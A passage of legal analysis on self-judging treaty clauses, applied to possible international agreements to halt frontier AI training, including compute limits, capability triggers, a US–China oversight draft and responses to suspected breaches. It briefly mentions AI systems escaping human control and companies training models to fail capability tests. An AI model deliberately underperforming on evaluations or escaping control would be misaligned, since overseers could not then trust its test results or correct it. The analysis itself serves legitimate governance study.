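The United States replied that national security was a matter for each government and it would not change its measures. It appealed all these rulings in January 2023, but there was nobody to hear the appeals. It took the same position in August 2025, when it agreed to consult Brazil about an earlier 50 per cent tariff but called the tariff a national security matter. According to The Annapurna Express's *US accepts Brazil's WTO consultation request over tariffs*, the United States also argued that some of Brazil's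 complaints were political and fell outside the WTO's procedures.

The argument for the American reading is serious. Judges know little about military threats, and a government that believes its security is at stake is unlikely to change course because a trade panel disagrees. A ruling that a powerful member ignores may do more damage to the WTO than no ruling. The United States adds that its trading partners could still claim compensation for lost trade without having to show a breach.

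But this is only a reason for a panel to be cautious, and it does not justify giving the list of situations no effect. If a member could exempt any tariff by using the word "security", its tariff promises would bind it only for as long as it wished. The panels' reading fits the text better. So far it has had no practical effect on the United States, because a ruling under appeal is not binding.

### What a court can still review

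The International Court of Justice considered another self-judging clause in *Djibouti v. France* in 2008. Bernard Borrel, a French judge working for Djibouti's justice ministry, was found dead in Djibouti in 1995. Djibouti asked France for its investigation file. A 1986 treaty required the two states to help each other in criminal cases, but let either refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents.

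The Court accepted that the clause gave France very wide discretion but held that France still had to use it in good faith. It examined the judge's reasons and found that they were of the kind the treaty allowed. It did not ask whether handing over the file would have harmed France.

Djibouti did win on one point, because another article of the treaty required a state to give reasons for refusing, and France had given it none. A court cannot test a government's good faith without knowing its reasons, so a self-judging clause is easier to review when it comes with a duty to give them.

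Lauterpacht had taken a much stricter view of self-judging terms in the *Norwegian Loans* case (1957). France sued Norway on behalf of French investors who held Norwegian bonds and wanted repayment in gold. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, except for matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". A state can rely on its opponent's exceptions as well as its own, so Norway said it understood the bonds to be a domestic matter. The Court agreed that it could not hear the case. It did not decide whether the French exception was valid, because neither state had challenged it.

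Lauterpacht agreed with the result but thought the exception was invalid, for two reasons. A government that can decide after a dispute arises whether it has accepted the Court's jurisdiction has not taken on a legal obligation. The Court's statute also gives the Court, not the parties, the power to settle disputes over its jurisdiction. He considered the exception so important to France's acceptance that the whole declaration was invalid too. He also thought the Court could not make the exception valid by checking France's good faith, since France had reserved the entire decision for itself.

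France removed the exception in 1959. The American declaration contained a similar one for as long as it was in force.

The objection is very strong against an exception like the French one, but it does not defeat every self-judging clause. France's treaty with Djibouti required it to help in most cases and to give reasons when it refused, so France had obligations to Djibouti whatever it thought of the Borrel file. The panels read Article XXI as also leaving members bound except in a few situations that others can verify. On the American reading, a member could release itself from any GATT obligation, and Lauterpacht's first reason would apply almost unchanged.

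### North Korea and the right to withdraw

Arms control treaties often let a state decide when to leave. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the events.

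North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. International inspectors had asked to see two sites that they suspected held nuclear waste, and North Korea complained that the inspectors were biased and that the United States and South Korea were holding a military exercise. Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider. On 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period ended, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal.

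North Korea revived its withdrawal on 10 January 2003 and said this would take effect at once, because only one day of the notice period was left. Article X does not provide for suspending a notice. One can argue that the first notice lapsed in 1993 and that North Korea had to give three months' notice again, with a new statement of reasons. On that view it could have left no earlier than April 2003. Others doubt that it ever validly left, since it was already violating its inspection agreement and had given reasons that the depositaries did not accept.

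The words "if it decides" clearly let the withdrawing state judge its own supreme interests. It is less clear that they let it treat any event as related to nuclear weapons, or one day's notice as meeting the three-month requirement. No court had jurisdiction over these points, and the treaty's members have never settled them. At their conferences, the chair has avoided the issue by having the secretariat keep North Korea's nameplate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, but in practice the members have avoided taking a position.

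The Security Council made the question less important in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. It demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, and ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and act in accordance with the obligations of the treaty's parties. These orders bound North Korea as a UN member, whether or not it was still a party to the treaty, though it did not obey them. The Council thus decided what North Korea had to do without deciding who had been right about Article X.

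### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal consisted of political commitments and was not a treaty, but the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which lifted UN sanctions subject to a "snapback" mechanism.

Snapback starts when a "participant State" notifies the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance of the deal. The sanctions then return unless the Council adopts a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, so Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back even if every other member objected. The negotiators designed the process this way to prevent Russia and China from protecting Iran with a veto.

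The resolution lets a participant act on its own belief that Iran broke the deal, without confirmation from a court or panel. This is close to the rule that Mexico wanted for countermeasures and failed to get. But the Council did not specify who decides whether a state is still a participant.

This gap mattered in August 2020, when the United States tried to use the mechanism. It had announced in May 2018 that it was ending its participation in the deal, but argued that it still counted as a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one. Russia replied with a principle from the International Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia, that a party cannot keep the rights of a relationship whose obligations it disowns.

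Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the American notification, and the Council's president declined to act on it. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. The Secretary-General replied that he could not proceed while it was uncertain whether the process had started, and almost no other government applied the sanctions. The United States withdrew its notification in February 2021.

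The American argument had some basis in the text, since the resolution listed the participants and gave no procedure for removing one. But it required reading "participant" to include a state that had publicly stopped participating. The United States declared the legal result alone, and without other states' agreement, the declaration changed only American policy.

France, Germany and Britain made their own notification on 28 August 2025. They had stayed in the deal, and the evidence against Iran was strong. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and in June the atomic energy agency's board had found it in breach of its inspection obligations. On 19 September four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and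 the thirty days ended on 27 September, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had returned. They argued that the three European states had broken the deal by failing to give Iran the promised economic relief and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. They said that a state in breach could not use the mechanism, and that the Europeans had also skipped the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had invoked that procedure in January 2020, after Iran began to exceed the limits.

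The European case was much stronger than the American one because nobody could say that the three states had left the deal. The vote also followed the steps in the resolution. But it did not settle the dispute, because the Council was voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, not on whether the notification was valid. Russia and China could still argue that the vote had no effect without a valid notification.

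Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025. That day China, Iran and Russia wrote to the United Nations to say that the resolution had ended, along with the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear file. The European states and the United States regarded six older resolutions as back in force, with no end date. Neither group had accepted the other's view by the end of 2025. They therefore disagreed about whether a 2010 resolution prohibits Russia from selling combat aircraft to Iran.

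### Silence and an express grant

A treaty that does not specify who decides differs legally from one that contains the words "which it considers", although in practice the state decides for itself under both. The visa treaty between A and B can illustrate the difference.

That treaty allows "short visits" without naming anyone to interpret the phrase. A court with jurisdiction would therefore interpret it for itself, and could find that B broke the treaty by turning remote workers away, even if B sincerely read the phrase differently.

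Suppose instead that the treaty covered "visits that the host state considers short". B's honest judgement would then settle what it owed A. A court could ask whether B really held that view and applied it to everyone alike, but could not find B in breach merely because the court itself would have judged differently. With no breach to answer, A could not take countermeasures, but it could still use retorsion.

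The International Court of Justice relied on this difference in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. A treaty of friendship between the two states allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The United States invoked it to defend, among other things, its trade embargo. The Court noted that the treaty, unlike Article XXI of the GATT, did not refer to what a party *considered* necessary. It therefore decided for itself whether the American measures had been necessary, and found that they had not.

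Drafters write "it considers" into some treaties and leave it out of others, which they would have no reason to do if every state already had the final word on its own obligations. Paragraph 81 of the Air Services award describes what a state may do when a treaty is silent on who decides, but it does not give the state the final word, as a self-judging clause would.

An express grant of the power to decide also extends no further than its wording. The United States could decide what its security required, but the panels decided whether there was an emergency. North Korea could judge its own supreme interests, but the treaty did not let it shorten the notice period. A participant's belief was enough to start snapback, but a state's belief that it was a participant did not make it one. On each of these points the treaty did not specify who decides, so the states again had to interpret it for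 themselves, and their disagreements remained where nobody could rule on them.

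## How a state may read its own duty to halt AI development

As of early December 2026, no treaty requires any state to stop or limit the training of AI models. Nothing else governments have signed or announced so far amounts to such an obligation.

### What binds states now

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes national defence and largely excludes research and development. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium on certain uses of AI "where it considers" them incompatible with those values. This clause is self-judging and obliges a government only to consider a moratorium.

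The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an agreement between President Trump and the heads of AI companies. The companies accepted voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026), and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It is not a treaty, so China could not accuse the United States of a breach even if every company ignored it. The White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Such regulation would bind the companies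 under American law, but the United States could repeal it without consulting any other government.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain plans to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

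The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported, but he has no power to impose one. All 193 UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). These measures commit states to cooperate and study the evidence, but not to limit training. AI was also at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but discussing AI does not in itself create an obligation.

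A state can bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so when its president and ministers said publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Court found that France had intended to be bound. A president who announced a halt to large training runs could create an obligation in the same way. That obligation would probably be read narrowly, because the Court said that when states limit their freedom by such statements, "a restrictive interpretation is called for". None of the announcements of autumn 2026 promised a halt.

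### What a state owes without a treaty

Suppose a company in state A is about to train a model much larger than any before it, and state B fears that nobody will be able to control the result. A says that no rule forbids the training. The Lotus principle supports A, and so does the International Court's 1986 statement that states have no limits on their armaments except those they have accepted.

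This shows only that A breaks no rule about AI training. A may still break a more general rule. The most relevant is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states, which goes back to the Trail smelter case.

The International Court of Justice explained this duty in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It is an obligation of conduct, as commentary from Columbia Law School explains. A state must act with due diligence, roughly the care a responsible government would take in the circumstances, but it does not have to achieve a particular result. The Court called the standard stringent for climate change because the threat is serious. It also held that a state can be in breach if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies.

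The opinion also limits how far a state may judge its own performance. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each party sets its own target, called a "nationally determined contribution", but the Court held that parties have only limited discretion in setting it.

The case for applying the duty to AI begins with the duty's history. Arbitrators created the rule on air pollution by analogy, and the International Court has never confined the idea to pollution. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility, deal with activities that international law does not prohibit. They define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers describe the danger from advanced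 AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues on such grounds that states already have an obligation to regulate AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction when serious harm is possible. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining. If that link also holds for AI, A cannot simply answer that nobody has proved its model dangerous.

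There are good arguments on the other side. The Commission limited its articles to activities that cause harm "through their physical consequences". Smoke from a smelter crosses a border by itself, but a trained model is a file that does nothing until someone runs it. A terrorist who used it to design a pathogen would be a separate cause. States have also never agreed on what the precautionary principle means, as a textbook quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges.

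Another difficulty is that there is little state practice on AI. By 2025 governments had spent more than thirty years negotiating climate treaties and approving reports on climate science. The UN's panel on AI is little more than a year old, and no government appears to have protested that another state's training run was unlawful.

The argument for extending the duty is convincing where a model could foreseeably cause physical harm abroad, because it would be strange if a state had to control its smelters but could ignore a laboratory that might cause a pandemic. It is much weaker as an argument for a halt. A could meet a duty of care by requiring tests, securing the model against theft, and informing and consulting B. B would have no veto over A's training run, just as Spain had none over the works at Lake Lanoux. Due diligence could require A to stop only if A had good reason to think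 that no safeguard would work.

A would make that judgement first. If a court later had jurisdiction, it would decide for itself whether A had taken enough care.

### A limit on the number of operations

A treaty could replace this general duty with a specific one. The most detailed proposal is the draft that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, annexed to *An International Agreement*. Under its central rule, a compute threshold, each party would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

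Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. They limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also note that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language, citing a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

That treaty also shows that a numerical limit does not end all disputes. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly reported that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Both governments knew what 150 kilotons meant, but the Americans had to estimate the size of each explosion from distant seismic readings, and the rock at the Soviet test site differed from the rock in Nevada. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance.

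Even with a compute threshold, the parties could disagree over what to count. The draft's definitions settle some of this. Computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a state might want to count a low-precision operation as a fraction of an operation. The draft requires it to use the total number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

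Other questions remain. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Suppose a company in A trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

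This is below the limit. But if an older model with 400 billion parameters wrote all the text, the total would be more than twice the limit. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which would add 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". A could argue in good faith that generating text changes no parameters and so does not count, and that the draft mentions data generation in a different definition, so the drafters could have included it here. B could answer that the definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and learns from them, and that it makes little sense to count generated text in one case but not the other. B could also point to the treaty's purpose, since a company that may generate unlimited text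 without it counting toward the limit can evade much of that limit. B's reading seems better to me in substance, but the wording favours A.

The place of training could cause a similar dispute. Each party promises not to permit runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Suppose a company based in A rents chips in a state outside the treaty. A could say that the run happens outside its jurisdiction. The draft's separate ban on research strengthens this argument, because it also bars the parties from hosting, funding or supervising prohibited work, and the article on training has no such list. B could reply that a company based in A is within A's jurisdiction wherever its chips are.

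These disputes concern borderline cases. A could not claim in good faith that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP complied because the model was harmless. The draft also rules out arguments about intent, since the parties must assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence.

A numerical limit stays the same even if the danger changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. B still could not insist that the treaty's purpose required a lower limit, because an interpreter may use the purpose to clarify the treaty's words but not to replace a figure.

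Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also prefer compute thresholds, partly because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a given score with less computing power than before. States would then have to agree on who sits on the panel and whether they must accept its figure.

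### A capability trigger with no named judge

Suppose instead that the treaty requires each party to halt further training "once an AI system can carry out AI research without human direction", but does not say who decides when this has happened.

State A's leading company has a model that designs and runs experiments for weeks. A researcher chooses the topic and reads the results on Fridays. State A says this is human direction, so its duty to halt has not been triggered. State B says directing research means guiding the work, and nobody guides this model between Fridays. Both readings fit the ordinary meaning of "direction".

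The word "can" is just as unclear. A may test the model as the company normally uses it, while B may think it should be tested with the best available tools. B can argue that the parties wanted to stop before a dangerous system existed, which favours its broader reading. A can answer that the parties chose a capability trigger instead of a low compute limit so that useful AI could continue, and that B's reading would defeat that purpose. A's case is stronger if the negotiating records show that the parties rejected a stricter trigger.

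A could not start by presuming that limits on sovereignty are read narrowly, since the International Court of Justice declined to do so in 2009. A would also breach good faith if it applied a stricter test to B's models than to its own, let the company train its model to fail the tests, or avoided testing so as not to learn the answer. But none of this would require A to adopt B's reading.

More careful drafting would help only up to a point. Finke considers limits on systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large fraction of today's intellectual work. One government could honestly think that a "large fraction" means a fifth, and another more than half. States may also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. Finke favours compute limits for now, because nobody has specified capability levels that a determined developer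 could not get around.

Timing further weakens this wording. If nobody knows what a model can do until after its training, the system the parties wanted to prevent may already exist by the time they have clear evidence that the trigger has been met.

A court with jurisdiction could still find A in breach, because the clause does not make A's opinion decisive. If no court had jurisdiction, A's reading would govern what A's companies did. If the negotiators named no judge because they could not agree on one, Reuter's argument about deliberate gaps suggests that a tribunal should not invent one.

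### A trigger that a named body declares

The third wording requires parties to halt when a particular body declares that a capability exists. A would then have to halt even if it thought the body was mistaken. A's own reading would matter only in determining whether the body had acted within its powers and what the declaration required.

The Scher draft contains a power of this kind. It creates a Coalition Technical Body, which supervises permitted training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can order a pause in one run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe.

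"Worrisome" is even vaguer than the capability trigger above, but this matters less because the technical body applies the term, so A would have to find other arguments. If the order followed a tip from B's intelligence service, A could argue that the power depends on monitoring and that a tip is not monitoring. If the order covered "runs similar to" one in B, A could argue that its own run used a different method and belonged to another class. States made similar arguments in the dispute over snapback sanctions on Iran, where they accepted the mechanism but disagreed about who was entitled to use it.

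A treaty can address some of these objections in advance by requiring states to obey an order while they contest it. Otherwise, state A could finish its training run while the dispute continued.

### Who decides under the US–China draft

How much power states lose to a named body also depends on who can overrule that body. In the Scher draft, an Executive Council could do so, and its first members would be the United States and China. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could later admit more members.

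| Decision | Who makes it under the draft |
|---|---|
| Approving a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both of whom must agree in writing |
| Pausing an approved run | The technical body, subject to a veto by any council member |
| Changing the compute thresholds | The technical body proposes and the council approves; the body's director-general can make urgent changes for thirty days |
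| Defining prohibited research | A division of the technical body to which every party sends a representative, subject to the same veto |
| Inspecting a suspected site | The council, by consensus |
| Finding a violation and settling a dispute | The council, which must generally decide by consensus |
| Amending the agreement | The council, by consensus, for all parties |

A party that suspects another of a violation must first raise it with the accused party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining party can then go to the council. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the accused party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The draft does not provide for a court or arbitral tribunal.

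Most states would give up real authority under this arrangement. If Brazil disagreed with the United States and China about whether a Brazilian run broke the rules, those two council members could rule against Brazil. They could also amend Brazil's obligations without its consent, which goes well beyond what most treaties allow.

The council members would keep much more of the power to judge their own compliance. If China accused the United States of a secret training run, the council could order an inspection or find a violation only if the United States agreed. Neither country could therefore obtain a binding determination against the other.

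The Permanent Court faced a similar problem in 1925, when it advised that the votes of Britain and Turkey did not count towards unanimity in their own dispute. China could argue for the same rule here, and could add that the draft requires consensus only for "proactive" council decisions, which a finding about a past event is not. But in a council of two, excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone, and it is hard to believe that the parties would have intended this. A larger council or a neutral third member would solve the problem better than any interpretation.

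The draft is also unclear about urgent changes to the thresholds. The director-general may lower a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days before it needs the council's approval. But a separate paragraph gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. The United States could read the veto as letting it cancel the change on the first day. China could reply that the thirty-day period would then have very little effect. China's reading is more convincing because it gives both provisions some effect.

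The veto sometimes works against the state that wants to train. A proposed run cannot start if American and Chinese inspectors disagree about it, but if their governments disagree about whether a past run was a violation, there is no finding. Negotiators who cannot agree on a neutral judge can still choose what happens in case of disagreement, and the draft's default favours caution only before training begins.

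### Relaxing the limits and leaving

States may also disagree about when a halt should end. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies a test for whether it has achieved its purpose, and they mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave.

He considers several conditions for raising a compute limit, such as a finding by an expert council that AI has become safe enough. Governments might resist this condition because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. He ranks accuracy as the most important quality of a condition, followed by respect for sovereignty and then ease of verification.

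Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. No state would have to accept an outsider's view on whether AI had become safe. But a state that wanted the halt to end could refuse every proposal and then refuse the extension.

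Both Finke and the Scher draft would let a state leave early because of extraordinary events. The draft uses almost the same words as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including "if it decides", so each government would judge its own supreme interests. Finke proposes four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far, so that members could respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable.

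This last duty would serve its purpose of making withdrawal much less useful to a state that wants to train larger models. It is also the duty such a state would be most likely to break.

Even if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may sometimes leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke suggests that one likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That argument would be difficult to win. In the Danube case, the International Court rejected Hungary's plea of changed circumstances partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. States that sign a treaty because AI is advancing quickly would similarly struggle to argue that they did not foresee further advances.

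### Whether a halt can survive self-interpretation

The strongest objection to letting states interpret a halt for themselves is that the state with the most advanced company has the most to lose by stopping and sees the evidence before anyone else. Even honest officials could find, in a doubtful case, that the conditions for a halt have not been met. A rival state will expect this and may interpret its own duty just as loosely, so both could continue training while sincerely believing that they comply.

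A mistake would also be harder to repair than in most treaty disputes. B can make up for wrongly turning away A's remote workers by admitting them later and paying compensation. But if A wrongly trains a system that escapes human control, a ruling against A may come too late to matter. The premise of *An International Agreement* is that nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once.

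A state's own reading of its duty is never final, and a state that misreads the duty is in breach even if it believed it was complying. But this gives B little protection if nobody can establish the breach before the training run ends.

The opposing argument is that powerful states will not join a halt that lets others decide what they must do. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States has told trade panels that its security is its own affair. Finke adds that governments' views of AI are likely to change faster than their views on other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. He expects a state that gives up too much sovereignty to be more likely to violate the agreement. Unless the parties can switch off each other's chips, he thinks the main consequence for a violator would be damage to its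 reputation.

The weight this deserves depends on how frightened the governments are. Finke expects states that take the danger more seriously to care less about sovereignty, and notes that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspections that had no precedent in a voluntary agreement. A government would probably accept limits on its own judgement in order to impose them on its rival if it thought one misread trigger could kill everyone, but not if it mainly feared losing an industry.

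The two arguments are also partly about different decisions. States most want the freedom to refuse new duties and to leave a treaty. A halt fails if they can also decide that their existing duties do not apply. A treaty could preserve the right to leave while setting a numerical limit on training operations and having joint inspectors count them. A government that wanted to train a model above the limit would then have to withdraw openly, and its rivals would have several months to respond.

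## Responding to another state's suspected breach of an AI halt

A state that suspects another of breaching an AI halt has to choose its response before anyone has ruled on whether there was a breach, and often no one ever rules on it. The dispute and figures below are invented.

Forty states have joined a treaty with two main rules. No party may allow a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and each must halt further training once one of its models can automate AI research. The treaty names nobody to decide when a model can do that, and no court has jurisdiction. The parties send each other monthly records of how their data centres use AI chips. Each may withdraw on four months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

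A company in state B trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is 60 per cent of the limit, so B has not broken the numerical rule. The company sells access to the model, and evaluators in state A test it. They find that it can plan, run and interpret experiments for days without help, and A concludes that B must halt. B's evaluators say that a person still has to choose which results are worth pursuing, and B lets the company carry on. Six months earlier, A had stopped its own leading company after a similar test result.

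| A's response | Must B be in breach? | Notice | Proportionality | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop voluntary chip sales | No | None | No legal test | Sales can resume |
| Withhold chip records from B | Yes | A demand, then notice and an offer to negotiate | Required | Good, if A keeps the records |
| Resume its own halted training as a countermeasure | Yes | The same | Required, and hard to show | Poor |
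| Suspend the treaty | Yes, and the breach must be material | Three months, except in special urgency | No separate test | Depends on what A does meanwhile |
| Withdraw | No | Four months | No legal test | A would have to rejoin |

### Chip sales and inspection records

If A has never promised to sell chips to B, stopping the sales is retorsion, and A does not have to be right about the model. But a halt treaty might contain such a promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests encouraging states to join by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Trade law could also be an obstacle. The GATT restricts export bans, so A might need to rely on its security exception. When European states banned Argentine imports in 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, other governments disputed whether that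 exception covered the ban.

Withholding the monthly records would be a countermeasure, because A has promised to send them. A must first notify B of its complaint. According to the International Law Commission (2007), this notice need not be in writing. A may also say what B should do, such as stop the training run, but this does not bind B. A should not wait too long, since a state can lose a claim by acquiescing in the breach.

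This countermeasure is easier to reverse than the American one under New START, because old records stay useful. In September, B could still use records of chip use in March to tell whether A trained a large model that month. A could restore most of what B had lost by handing over the full records later, if it had stored them in a way B could trust.

A would have to keep sending the records to the other 38 parties, because a countermeasure may target only the state in breach. If all records go to a shared office that passes them on, A may be unable to withhold them from B alone. If the treaty lets inspectors investigate complaints, A must still admit the inspectors, because a state may not suspend a procedure for settling the dispute.

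### Resuming halted training

A's government may prefer to let its own company resume training. It could justify this with the Air Services tribunal's argument that countermeasures restore equality between the two sides.

The main obstacle to A resuming training as a countermeasure is that A owes its halt to every party to the treaty. A countermeasure excuses A only towards B, and A cannot resume training towards B alone. *Countermeasures* accepts that such measures may incidentally harm third states, for example when their companies lose business. But if a third state has its own right to the performance that A withholds, A has no excuse towards that state. A would therefore be in breach towards the other 38 states even if it was right about B.

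A countermeasure must also aim to make the other state comply, but if B sees A resume training, B is at least as likely to speed up its own training as to halt it.

A might also be unable to undo fully what it had done. It could switch off the chips and delete the new model, although B would have trouble confirming that no copy survived. But A's researchers would still know which methods had worked. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. If A's researchers made a discovery of that size before A returned to the halt, a model trained at the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could match one that would previously have needed 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A would be complying again, but the limit would restrain it much less.

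According to the Commission's commentary, countermeasures are not meant to create "new situations which cannot be rectified". They need to be reversible only "as far as possible", which the commentary explains as a duty to choose the reversible measure when several lawful and effective ones are available. A still has a reversible measure, since it can withhold its records. A can point out that B has been gaining knowledge too, but its best reply is that withholding records will not stop B. That reply might help A somewhat if the treaty had only two parties, but the treaty has forty, and the reply does not help A justify its conduct towards the other 38.

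### Suspending the treaty or leaving it

The law of treaties offers A a better legal basis for the same training. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention usually requires the other parties to agree unanimously before they suspend a treaty over a material breach. But if the treaty is one under which a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position with regard to further performance, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. Suspension would release A from its obligations to all the parties, which a countermeasure cannot do.

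The breach must be real and material. A real breach would easily count as material, because the duty to halt is one of the treaty's two main rules. A would have to give the usual three months' notice, and B would certainly object.

Even a valid suspension might not free A to train whatever it liked. Under Article 72, a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything during the suspension that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. If A trained a model far more capable than B's, that might make the halt impossible to restore.

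A can withdraw under the treaty's withdrawal clause even if B has not breached the halt. The clause lets A judge its own supreme interests, so an honest fear of B's model would probably be enough, although A must keep to the halt during the notice period. Without such a clause, A might be unable to leave. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention's rule that a party may withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A halt meant to last until AI is safe is unlikely to imply a right to leave early.

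The legal risk of these options is therefore a poor guide to their danger. If A mistakenly believes that B has breached the halt and withholds a month of records from B in response, A breaks the law. Acting on the same belief, A can lawfully withdraw and, four months later, start a training run of any size, subject only to general duties such as the duty to prevent harm abroad.

### How often an alarm would be right

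Suppose that 5 per cent of suspected cases are real breaches. A's tests catch 90 per cent of the real breaches but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other cases. Out of 1,000 suspected cases, the results would be:

| | Real breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Out of every 140 alarms, 45 (about 32 per cent) indicate an actual breach. The tests are fairly good, but breaches are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones.

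If A took a countermeasure after every alarm, 45 of its countermeasures would be lawful and 95 wrongful under the objective standard, however sincere A was. The standard sets no level of confidence at which a state may act, so A cannot defend itself by showing that it followed a sensible testing procedure.

These figures also depend on A's reading of the trigger being correct. If there is an even chance that a court would prefer B's reading, under which there was no breach, the probability that A is right falls to about 16 per cent.

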